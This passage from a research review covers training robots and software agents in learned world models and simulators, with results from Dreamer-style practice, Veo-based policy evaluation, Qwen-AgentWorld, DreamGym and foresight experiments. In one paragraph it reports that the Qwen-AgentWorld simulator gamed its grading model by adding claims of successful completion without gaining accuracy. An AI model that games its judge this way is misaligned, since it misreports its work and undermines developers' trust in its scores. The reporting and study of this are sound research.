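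Engineers can also make conventional simulators more faithful. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes simulations that the company reconstructs from recordings of a physical task. World Labs says policies trained entirely in these simulations work on real robots, though it is describing its own product.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the policy practise the four test scenes in WorldGym, without using the robot. They gave it only the first image and the instruction from each scene. Its real success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, though if this was again 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. This is close to the idea of an agent that rehearses a task until it rarely fails and only then acts, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks.

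### Practising a new task without losing the old ones

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent that loss. Their robot had a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a movement. For a given image and instruction, the same starting noise always leads to the same movement. They left this policy unchanged and trained a small separate network to choose the noise. Practice could therefore change which movements the robot made, but every movement still came from the original policy.

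The researchers trained the world model on six hours of recordings in which people moved the robot's arm around a table by remote control with no set task, then froze it. The base policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks. Another small network had learned from the same demonstrations to recognise success, and its output served as the reward in the episodes that the world model generated.

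The robot practised three tasks in turn, each for about half an hour on one graphics processor. During the later tasks, the world model generated episodes of the earlier ones from stored first images, and training penalised the small network for changing its choices in those episodes. A second penalty, similar to the one in Dreamer 4's training, kept the movements close to those of the unsteered policy.

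Before practice, the policy succeeded in 50% to 55% of real trials. Practice raised this by 40 percentage points for opening a drawer, 20 for moving a slider and 30 for switching on a light. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the 20-point gain is four more successes and could be chance. The average gain of 30 points across the three tasks is too large to be chance. Without rehearsal of earlier tasks, the policy lost about half of the gain by the end of the sequence.

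None of the real trials was used for training, but people had supplied six hours of play and 700 demonstrations. The robot also practised with the same table and furniture that the world model had learned from.

Tharwat and colleagues also report a case in which the world model was too inaccurate for practice. They replayed demonstrations from LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark, in a world model that had not been trained on those tasks. Policies that imitated the original demonstrations succeeded in 74.9% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for policies that imitated the replays. On tasks the world model had been trained on, the two success rates were within a few points of each other. The team trained on the new tasks in the benchmark itself and used the world model only to rehearse old tasks, for which it was still accurate enough. A developer who has demonstrations of a task could use the same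 comparison to check a simulator before practising in it.

### What a more accurate world model is worth

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides the best-controlled real-world evidence on simulator accuracy. It compares two policies, one trained in a world model and the other in the same model after it had additional training on simulated examples of what happens when a robot takes different actions from the same state. Each policy had 50 real trials in each of four scenes, with the same object positions for both. The policies ran one after the other in random order, and the operator did not know which was which.

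Policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of trials, and those trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5%. The gain was largest, from 14% to 62%, in a scene where the robot had to complete two steps in a row. We would expect this if errors compound from one step to the next, but a single scene is weak evidence.

*GroundedDream* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Its world model learned from 80 recordings of a real robot. Practice in the model raised real-world success by 8 points on average over four tasks, and by 20 points after the researchers corrected the model's physical behaviour. Both experiments used reinforcement learning on imagined episodes, so more accurate episodes seem to have helped a lot.

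### A reasoning model that learned to use a robot

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used conventional simulators and no demonstrations to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can reason about text and images but could barely control a robot before this training. In each round, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in writing, and states how far the gripper should move and turn. Ordinary control software carries out the move and stops the arm before the model looks again.

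Like World-Gymnast, the training compared attempts in groups of eight, but here the simulator itself reported success or failure. A model that rarely succeeds learns slowly this way because few groups contain a success. If all starts were equally hard, about 15% of groups would contain one at a success rate of 2%, and about 3% at a rate of 0.4%. Tang and colleagues therefore began with three easier sets of tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. By the time they added the fourth and hardest set, the model's success rate on it had risen from 0.4% to 39% without any practice on those tasks. After training on all four sets, its success rate over the whole benchmark had risen from 1.6% to 74.4%.

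The model then practised with a two-armed robot in a second simulator, RoboDojo. One task was to pick up objects, and the other was to push three blocks into a row with a set square. It practised for about 350,000 episodes in total, not counting the discarded groups. Tang and colleagues then tested it on a different two-armed robot in the real world with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

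| Stage of training | Pick up an object, simulated | Pick up an object, real | Align blocks, simulated | Align blocks, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before robot training | 10.7% | 0 of 20 | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| After LIBERO | 39.9% | 6 of 20 | 17.0% | 1 of 10 |
| After LIBERO and RoboDojo | 71.2% | 12 of 20 | 78.8% | 6 of 10 |

The final model succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, or 60%. On the two tasks tested both in simulation and on hardware, the success rate fell by about 11 points for picking up objects and 19 for aligning blocks. Weighting the simulated rates by the number of real trials of each task gives an overall drop from about 74% to 60%. The 74.4% on LIBERO is not a suitable baseline for the sim-to-real gap, because LIBERO covers other tasks and a one-armed robot.

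Thirty trials are too few to measure the gap precisely. The results are consistent with a true success rate of about 42% to 75%, so the gap could be almost zero or more than 30 points. The simulated and real tests also differed in the robot, the objects and the limits on an episode. The model had 25 rounds in each real trial, and six of its 12 failures happened because it ran out. In three others the blocks ended up out of line, in two the model knocked over an air pump, and in one a tennis ball rolled away.

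The failures were also concentrated on particular objects. The final model picked up a rope, a screw, a remote control and a toy turtle on both attempts, but never the air pump or a brush.

The arm stops after every move so the model can look before choosing the next one. This probably made the transfer to hardware easier, though Tang and colleagues don't test it. The simulator doesn't need to reproduce a motor's exact timing if the arm is at rest between moves, and the model can correct a miss in the next round. But the arm is slow, because the model reasons for about four seconds before each move, even on very fast hardware.

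Practice carried over better to a new robot than to many new tasks. In RoboLab, a third simulator, the model's success rate over 120 unfamiliar tasks rose from 5.4% to 37.3%. But over RoboDojo's full set of 42 tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 540 episodes, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In more than two-thirds of the episodes, it reached the limit of how much text and how many images it could hold in memory before finishing.

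### Ranking policies before using a robot

RoboDojo overestimated the success rates of all three versions of Tang and colleagues' model, but ranked them correctly on both tasks, as far as the real trials can show. A simulator that ranks policies correctly is useful even if its success rates are wrong, because a developer with 20 candidate policies can use it to choose the best few for real trials.

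*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) may be the largest test of this idea on real robots so far. The team, at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. It then ran eight versions of a robot policy in the video model and on real robots, starting from 80 matching combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting further tests in altered scenes.

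To check the order, the team used the mean maximum rank violation. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, v_{ij}\left|R_i-R_j\right|$$

For each policy, the MMRV takes the worst ranking mistake involving that policy, measured by the gap between the two policies' real success rates, and then averages over the $n$ policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies raises the MMRV only slightly. The measure uses only the order of the predicted rates. If four policies really succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and a simulator predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the MMRV is 0 and the correlation is 1, both perfect scores, although the predictions are too low by 25 points on average.

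The Veo video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones but were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most harm the strongest policy's performance. Having to handle unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by a new background, and extra objects nearby did the least. The MMRV for this comparison was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. All the policies did so badly with unfamiliar objects that it was harder to tell them apart.

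The video model could also be used to find specific dangers. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The Gemini Robotics Team rebuilt such scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. A simulator can be useful for this without giving an accurate failure rate, because engineers can learn what to investigate from a single predicted accident.

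### Why the absolute rates are wrong

Different world models err in different directions, so developers can't add a fixed correction to a simulator's success rates. Veo's rates were too low, perhaps because faults in the video spoiled some attempts that would have worked. In one example, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although that comparison had only five real attempts for each policy and task.

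Training mostly on successful demonstrations can make a world model too optimistic, as Dreamer 4's developers foresaw. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. In tests with a real arm, a world model fine-tuned only on successes predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 90% of the movements that had failed. Training on the altered demonstrations, including the failures, reduced this to 33%.

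Making a world model more pessimistic is not enough. In one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failing movements, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successful ones, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

Realistic images also don't guarantee that a simulated episode will end as the real one did. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic measures of video quality with people's judgements of whether generated episodes ended as the real ones had. World models with steadier backgrounds tended to match the real endings less well, because a model can get a perfect score for steadiness by generating a still picture, whatever the robot does. Some models also began well but failed to keep objects or the camera's viewpoint consistent over 40 seconds, five times the length of the Veo episodes.

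### When the ranking fails

A world model can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five world models on three robot policies whose real success rates were known. With computation reduced to two steps of noise removal per prediction, some of the models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Developers want to save computation this way, so they need to check the ranking again with the number of steps they intend to use.

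A world model can also predict success rates correctly but get the reasons for failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with reference runs in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. The model whose success rates agreed best with the reference runs had a correlation of 0.60 for success, but only 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for execution failures. The seven models' average errors in how often policies failed at particular stages ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points. A developer who used these models to decide what a policy should practise next could easily choose the wrong thing.

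Ranking policies also gets harder as they improve. A tester needs about 430 real trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 90% and a 95% success rate. Most of these studies ran far fewer trials per policy, so they can show that a simulator ranks good policies above poor ones, but not that it ranks two good ones correctly.

The policies in the Veo study had learned from demonstrations, not from practice in the video model that scored them. A policy that had practised in that model might outrank a better one by exploiting the model's errors. Developers who want to use world models for both training and ranking would do better to use a different model for each, provided that the two don't make the same errors.

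## Software agents trained on environments imitated by a language model

Software looks easier to simulate than a robot arm, since an agent at a computer mostly reads and writes text. Practising on the real program is often awkward because a search engine's results change from day to day, a company's internal system may be closed to outsiders, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A language world model avoids these problems by writing what the software would have displayed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) trained one language model to imitate seven kinds of software environment, then trained agents inside the imitation and tested them on real software.

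### How the model learned to imitate a computer

The seven environments are terminals, coding tools, search engines, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and services that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to databases, calendars and the like. For phones, websites and desktops, the model writes a structured description of the screen instead of drawing it. In every case it computes

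$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

where $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted response, $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are all the responses and actions so far, and $c$ is a written briefing. The briefing lists the actions the agent may take. It can also describe the starting state (installed programs, files, the contents of a database) and give instructions for the simulation. One briefing specifies a computer with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package should download normally and then fail to unpack.

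The Qwen Team collected more than 10 million records of real interaction. It ran agents on its own servers, phones and virtual machines, gathered published terminal recordings and tool logs, and reused records from the development of its other models.

Training had three stages. The model first learned to continue the records, along with texts on law, medicine, finance and other subjects that a simulated service might involve. Many responses in the records only echo the request, so training ignored most of those responses. The model then trained on 7,094 examples in which a written chain of reasoning led to the prediction. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 records. For each record, the model predicted a single response, and another language model graded it against the real one.

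During this last stage, the simulator learned to get higher marks from its judge without becoming more accurate. It added remarks to its predictions saying that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The Qwen Team tightened the marking instructions and gave a tenth of the weight to programs that check certain answers exactly.

The finished model can work through fairly long chains of cause and effect. In one case it had to predict the output of a command that fetches a page from a local server and passes it to a formatting program. It reasoned that the server had never started because Node.js was missing, so the formatter would receive nothing and stop with a particular error message.

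### How faithful the imitation is

To measure the simulator's fidelity, the Qwen Team took 2,170 moments from strong agents' sessions on nine established benchmarks. For each one, the simulator receives the real history up to that point and predicts the environment's next response. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and scores it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. Anything that follows from the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly, but a detail such as a process number only has to be plausible.

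The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4. It scored 68.5 on coding tools but only 37.8 on search, though that was the best search score of any model tested. To predict search results accurately, a model would have to know what is on the web. These scores are far from perfect, but they rate quality rather than the percentage of correct predictions, so they can't be used as the error $e$ in the simulation lemma.

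On a separate set of automatic checks, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% and Qwen-AgentWorld scored 67.1%. Qwen-AgentWorld passed only 51.2% of the checks on terminal sessions where the right response depended on something much earlier in the session.

The 58.7 was also measured under easier conditions than a practice session, because the benchmark supplies the real history at every step. In a practice session, the history consists of the simulator's own earlier predictions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks by having a language model simulate ALFWorld, a game of household chores, using only a prompt. Agents completed 97% of the simulated tasks, but the same actions completed only 3% when replayed in the actual game. Agents that played the actual game from the start completed 93%.

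In one simulated game, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a command that ALFWorld doesn't support. The simulator reported that the box was in place, and the agent then finished the task in a situation the real game had never reached. Everything after the false response was consistent with it, so nothing looked wrong.

Replaying fixed actions is a harsh test, because the agent can't react when the real game rejects a command. An agent playing live might have recovered, but training in this simulator would still have rewarded it for using a command that doesn't exist in the real game.

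Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a reference book compiled from 40 recorded games and had it keep an explicit record of the current state. Agents now succeeded in 88% of simulated tasks, and 85% of the tasks succeeded on replay. In SciWorld, a game of laboratory experiments, the same changes raised success on replay only from 45% to 60%. So a language model can imitate a simple game well if it has good records of the game, but not if it has only general knowledge of how such games work.

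### Practice with planned faults

The Qwen Team found much the same when it trained agents to use tools. It let a fairly small model that already had general training practise in Qwen-AgentWorld, then tested it on two benchmarks. Tool Decathlon covers 32 software applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks involving services such as Notion, GitHub and the database Postgres.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
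|---|---:|---:|
| No simulated practice | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain simulated practice | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Practice with planned faults and a detailed starting state | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Plain practice did not meaningfully improve results on Tool Decathlon, and it improved results on MCPMark by about four tasks. The Qwen Team attributes this to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. For example, if an agent asks for a customer's record and the briefing doesn't describe the database, the simulator has to invent one.

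In the version that worked, each briefing described the hidden contents of the service, its permissions and the final state that counted as success. It also listed faults for the simulator to introduce, such as returning errors intermittently, splitting results over several pages, leaving out an intermediate result, or completing only part of a batch. This resembles domain randomisation for robots, except that the developers choose faults that agents are known to handle badly.

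The improvement on MCPMark is roughly 15 more tasks out of 127, somewhat more than chance would readily explain. The improvement on Tool Decathlon is less certain. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the faults from that of the extra information, which may well have mattered more. The Qwen Team wrote these briefings from sessions in which much stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, had solved tasks in real environments. It kept only the sessions that passed an automatic check, so each simulated exercise depended on a real success.

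Some independent evidence suggests that practising with faults helps. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested 21 models on tool tasks with deliberate disturbances and found that failures while a tool was running were among the hardest to handle. A small model trained only on other disturbances, such as misleading tool descriptions, closed about 27% of the gap on these failures, probably because it had learned to keep retrying.

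The quality of the simulator mattered too. In another experiment, the Qwen Team generated 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and appointments. Practice in Qwen-AgentWorld raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, almost no gain. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50.8 on the fidelity benchmark, eight points below Qwen-AgentWorld. This single comparison suggests that a modest loss of fidelity can remove most of the benefit of practice.

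### Practice in invented worlds

For search, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds instead of continuing to imitate the real web. Each world is based on a database of 300 to 500 invented but consistent facts. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with invented models from real brands. The agent answers questions about a world by searching it, and Qwen-AgentWorld generates the search results and web pages.

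Using invented facts forces the agent to search, because it can't answer from memory. It also prevents the agent from learning false things about the real world, as it might if the simulator made up plausible results for real questions.

The test was WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the live web. Its main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. Practice in the invented worlds raised the small model's score from 34.0 to 50.3 and a much larger model's from 70.1 to 74.0. The small model still had difficulty getting complete rows right, though its score by row rose from 13.7 to 24.2.

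Qwen-AgentWorld imitated search worse than any other environment, yet practice in simulated search produced the largest gain. This may be because the fidelity benchmark penalises a simulator when its results don't match the real web, whereas the agent practised in an invented world. There, the simulator only had to stay consistent with its own database and behave roughly like a search engine, which is enough for an agent to learn to rephrase a query or combine several sources.

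In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested training in invented worlds without using a language model as the simulator. Their software generated fictional people, a short article about each, and questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" They trained small models to search either these articles or real Wikipedia, using 55,000 questions for each. On tests that drew on the same edition of Wikipedia, the models trained on Wikipedia scored higher, with 56.7 against 52.2 for one three-billion-parameter model. On tests built from newer articles, the two Qwen models scored higher after training on the invented articles, but this did not hold for every model tried.

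Kabra and colleagues also compared scores on questions about real things with those on otherwise identical questions with made-up names and facts. The three-billion-parameter model initially scored 8 points higher on the real ones because it could partly rely on memory. Training on Wikipedia widened this gap to 11 points, and training in invented worlds removed it.

Adding identifying details to the questions, such as a person's hobby, was expected to make the task harder. Instead, the agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare detail was often enough to bring up the right article. This shortcut made them worse at real questions, which have to be broken into steps. They learned it even though the simulator contained no factual errors.

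### Whether simulation beat a live search engine

The Qwen Team also trained the same small model on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent that practised in invented worlds reached 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for the agent trained on live search. The Qwen Team describes this result as surpassing training in the real environment.

The result is impressive because WideSearch uses the real web, which the simulator-trained agent had never searched during this training. But the comparison covers only 60 steps, so it doesn't show how well either agent would have done with more training. The two agents must also have practised on different questions, since a live search engine can't answer questions about made-up facts. Some of the difference in their results could come from the questions.

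The simulator was also designed to teach, which a live search engine is not. The Qwen Team instructed it to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering", and to mix relevant results with background material. A fairer comparison would use a live search engine with the same handicap, such as shortened snippets. The comparison they made supports the claim that a well-designed exercise can teach more than ordinary experience, but it doesn't show that an imitation is a better source of experience than the thing it imitates.

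The simulated practice still depended on real experience, because the simulator had learned from more than 10 million real records. Dreamer 4 similarly relied on 2,541 hours of human play, but this simulator covers seven kinds of environment, so developers can build it once and use it for many tasks.

Both agents also learned to search less, going from about five searches per task to about 3.5, but they differed in how many full pages they opened. The simulator-trained agent's average rose from 2.5 to 4.0 pages per task, while the live-trained agent's fell from 2.5 to 1.5. This was because the simulated snippets left out the answer, so the agent did better by opening pages, whereas real snippets often contained enough information to answer without doing so.

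Opening more pages was probably the better habit for WideSearch, since filling in a large table takes details that snippets leave out. The same habit would waste time if a user wanted to know when a shop closes. A developer who designs a simulator to be instructive is also choosing the agent's habits, and has to check that they suit the work the agent will do.

### How other teams' results compare

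*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and several universities, describes DreamGym, the closest independent comparison. Its simulator is a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on recorded interactions. Before each response, the model looks up similar recorded steps and reasons about what should happen. It also creates variations of the tasks the agent solves about half the time, since those are the most useful for training.

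Chen and colleagues trained three models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, which gives six results for each environment. WebShop is a shopping site built for research, and WebArena consists of working copies of several kinds of website. The table shows the average success rates.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80,000 steps in the real environment | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
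| Simulated practice only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulated practice, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Simulated practice alone came close to real training on WebShop and fell short on ALFWorld. It was clearly ahead only on WebArena, where real training hardly worked, partly because WebArena has no reliable way to reset a website after each attempt. Even there, simulated practice led to success rates of only 9% to 15%. (The text of the paper speaks of rates above 30%, which its own table contradicts.)

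The most useful result, in the last row, is that agents that practised in simulation and then took 5,000 real steps did at least as well on average as agents that took 80,000 real steps, and noticeably better on WebShop. DreamGym's results therefore support the Qwen Team's conclusion that simulated practice carries over to the real environment, but they make a better case for using simulation to reduce the number of real trials than to replace them. DreamGym's agents trained for websites did poorly in ALFWorld, so what they learned didn't carry over to a very different environment.

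In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), Li, Inan and colleagues report another case in which training in simulation led to higher scores. They trained a model on office tasks, either in the real test environment or with OpenAI's o4-mini imitating it. The simulator-trained model completed 64.7% of tasks that involved two applications and 34.5% of those that involved three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the model trained in the real environment. The percentages imply a little over 50 tasks of each kind, so the differences are only two or three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

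Their explanation is that when an action failed, the real software returned a short fixed error message, while the simulator described the problem, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Like Qwen-AgentWorld's search snippets, the simulator's messages were more instructive than the real ones.

*Agent World Model* (2026) is less favourable to language models as simulators. GPT-5 wrote a program and a database for each of the paper's 1,000 practice environments, so that the program, not a language model, responded to the agent. Other agents practised the same tasks with GPT-5 making up the responses. Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, practice with the programs raised the overall score in all nine cases, while practice with GPT-5 as the simulator raised it in four, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

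A program keeps track of what the agent has changed, which language models do poorly over long sessions. The generated programs had many bugs, some of which made tasks impossible, but the agents still benefited. This fits the Qwen Team's finding that plain simulation helps little. A language model makes more sense as a simulator when the program would be hard to write, as with a search engine that covers the whole web.

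### Learning to predict also improves the agent

In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team trained the small model only to predict single responses from real environments, as it had trained the simulator, and then tested the model as an agent. The model had no simulated practice, and during this training it made no searches, ran no commands and completed no tasks.

It still became a better agent. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On one of the OpenClaw benchmarks, it improved from 53.6 to 64.9, although its training had included no OpenClaw records. The WideSearch gain is about as large as that from 60 steps of practice on a live search engine, though the amounts of training are hard to compare.

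The Qwen Team attributes the result to the agent becoming better at predicting what its actions would do. On Terminal-Bench, the agent often predicted in its reasoning what a command would produce. These predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% afterwards.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. The original model predicted that changing the delivery route would solve the problem, and it tried one routing setting after another until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the route. The model then added the address to the known recipients, and the mail went through.

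This is a plausible account of the improvement, but the evidence is incomplete. The accuracy figures cover only the steps at which the model made a prediction, and those steps may have been different after training. The Qwen Team also compared the trained model only with its starting point, not with a model given as much reinforcement learning on an unrelated kind of reasoning, so part of the gain could come from practice in reasoning carefully about long records. If the explanation is right, though, real records are useful both for building a simulator and for training the agent directly.

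### Real software, but not real use

MCPMark and Tool Decathlon run real software, and WideSearch uses the real web, so an agent can't do well on them by exploiting an error in Qwen-AgentWorld. In that respect, they are much better evidence than a test inside another simulator. But they are still benchmarks, in which users don't change their minds partway through a task and a damaged database can be reset.

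Even after the best simulated practice, the Qwen Team's small agent was far from reliable, failing about two-thirds of the tasks on both tool benchmarks.

Li, Inan and colleagues also measured how consistently a model trained on invented records of customer-service work completed the same task. On retail tasks with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 61.7% of single attempts but completed only 38.6% of tasks three times out of three. A larger model from another developer would have seemed about equally dependable from its 63.2% success rate on single attempts, but it completed 46.5% of tasks all three times.

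## Agents given a perfect simulator at the moment of decision

In nearly all the training described so far, developers decided when and how much the agent practised. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents can rehearse well on their own initiative when the simulator is perfect. The agents could try a move in an exact copy of the environment before committing to it, so if the copy didn't help them, simulator errors couldn't be the reason.

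### Looking ahead before acting

Li and colleagues explain that an agent can use decision-time simulation to compare several candidate actions or to check the one it already prefers for problems. Looking further ahead soon takes much more computation. With four possible actions at each step, looking one step ahead takes four predictions, but there are 1,024 possible five-step sequences.

AlphaZero handles this by searching only the most promising lines of play. WebDreamer, a system for web agents, looks just one step ahead and has a language model score the predicted outcomes. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that this raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a web benchmark from 26% to 37%. In both systems a fixed program controls when to simulate and how to use the results, whereas Qian and colleagues let the agent decide both.

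### Nine models and an exact copy

The agents were nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They had four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a target in a simulated home, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a bad push can leave a box permanently stuck. An episode lasted at most 15 turns of up to three moves each.

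Each model did the tasks in three modes. In the first, it wasn't told about the simulator. In the second, its instructions described the simulator and gave examples, and the model chose at each turn whether to simulate or act. In the third, it was instructed to simulate before acting. The reported percentages imply 684 episodes per model in each mode. The last column of the table shows the share of episodes in which the model used the optional simulator at least once.

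| Model | Success with no simulator | Simulator optional | Simulator compulsory | Used it when optional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
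| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

The optional simulator lowered the success rates of six models. The paper's summary gives losses of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 percentage points, which is too much to be chance. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, but they had just six and 14 more successes in 684 episodes, so their gains may be due to chance.

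Many episodes ended differently between modes for reasons unrelated to simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in one of its 300 navigation episodes, yet 93 of the 300 ended differently than in the first mode, 46 better and 47 worse. The longer instructions may have changed the model's behaviour, or its answers may vary from run to run. Qian and colleagues ran each case once per mode, so their counts of cases where the simulator "helps" or "hurts" include a lot of this noise.

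The poor results when simulator use was compulsory are partly due to the rules of the test. A simulated move seems to use one of the 15 turns, just as a real one does. GPT-4o-mini spent an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns simulating, which left about two for the task.

Rehearsal should be most useful on the frozen lake task, where episodes are short and one wrong step can end the attempt. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% with no simulator to 89% when the simulator was optional and 91% when it was compulsory. But this result comes from 64 episodes per mode, and GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 86% to 67% when it had to simulate.

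Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about pictures and let them use a video generator as a simulator. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. Ignoring the simulator may have been sensible, since a video generator's output is only a guess about what a picture leaves out.

### Three ways to waste a good prediction

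To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases in which the simulator had apparently helped or hurt, and listed the reasons. GPT-4o then assigned reasons to the remaining cases by comparing the episodes with and without a simulator. It agreed with the human readers on the main reason in 82% of the original 60 cases. Qian and colleagues put the misuse of predicted outcomes at about 15%, and trace the failures to three decisions.

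The first is when to simulate. Some models rarely simulated, while others simulated the same situation repeatedly. Episodes with more simulation succeeded less often, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign of confusion. But hard episodes would produce the same pattern, because they lead to both more simulation and more failure.

Models also had trouble interpreting the simulator's output, especially on the picture questions. They tended to form one guess and use the simulator to confirm it. A vague request produced an ambiguous video, which the model could easily take as support for a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival guesses and seeing which fits best.

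Finally, models often failed to act on what they had seen in the simulator. They got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without progress. Sometimes they trusted their original belief over the simulator's output. The instructions may have encouraged that trust, because they described the output as "predictive, not authoritative" even when it came from an exact copy of the environment.

These explanations are plausible, but GPT-4o had to give a reason for every case, including any that differed only by chance.

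### When a program organises the lookahead

The models in this experiment are old as of late 2026, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Nobody seems to have repeated the three modes with the strongest current models. Chen and Chen have more recently tested three open models, two of them recent, but only on the narrower question of whether a model can use a correct prediction if a program handles the rest.

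The test used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, a game of household chores, each with four candidate actions. Planning software worked out which action was best. The model read a note about each action and rated the action from 1 to 9, and the program took the one with the highest rating. Only the notes differed between conditions. The table shows how often the choice was correct.

| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
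|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The real outcome, with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| The full real outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

All three models made better choices when they saw what would really happen. For the two larger ones, most of the gain came from seeing objects they couldn't have predicted, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An exact copy of an environment reveals hidden information like this, but a simulator built from general knowledge can't.

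The models' own predictions didn't help at all. In one case, the agent was standing at a bin containing the CD it needed. It predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, so it rated that action above picking up the CD. In the actual game, going to the bin does nothing because the agent is already there.

By contrast, when playing 134 new games in full, Qwen3.8-27B completed 81.3% without notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with the real outcomes. Yet only about a third of the target objects it predicted were actually there. A note repeating what the agent had last seen at each place gave two-thirds of the benefit. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions worked mainly by reminding the agent of what it already knew.

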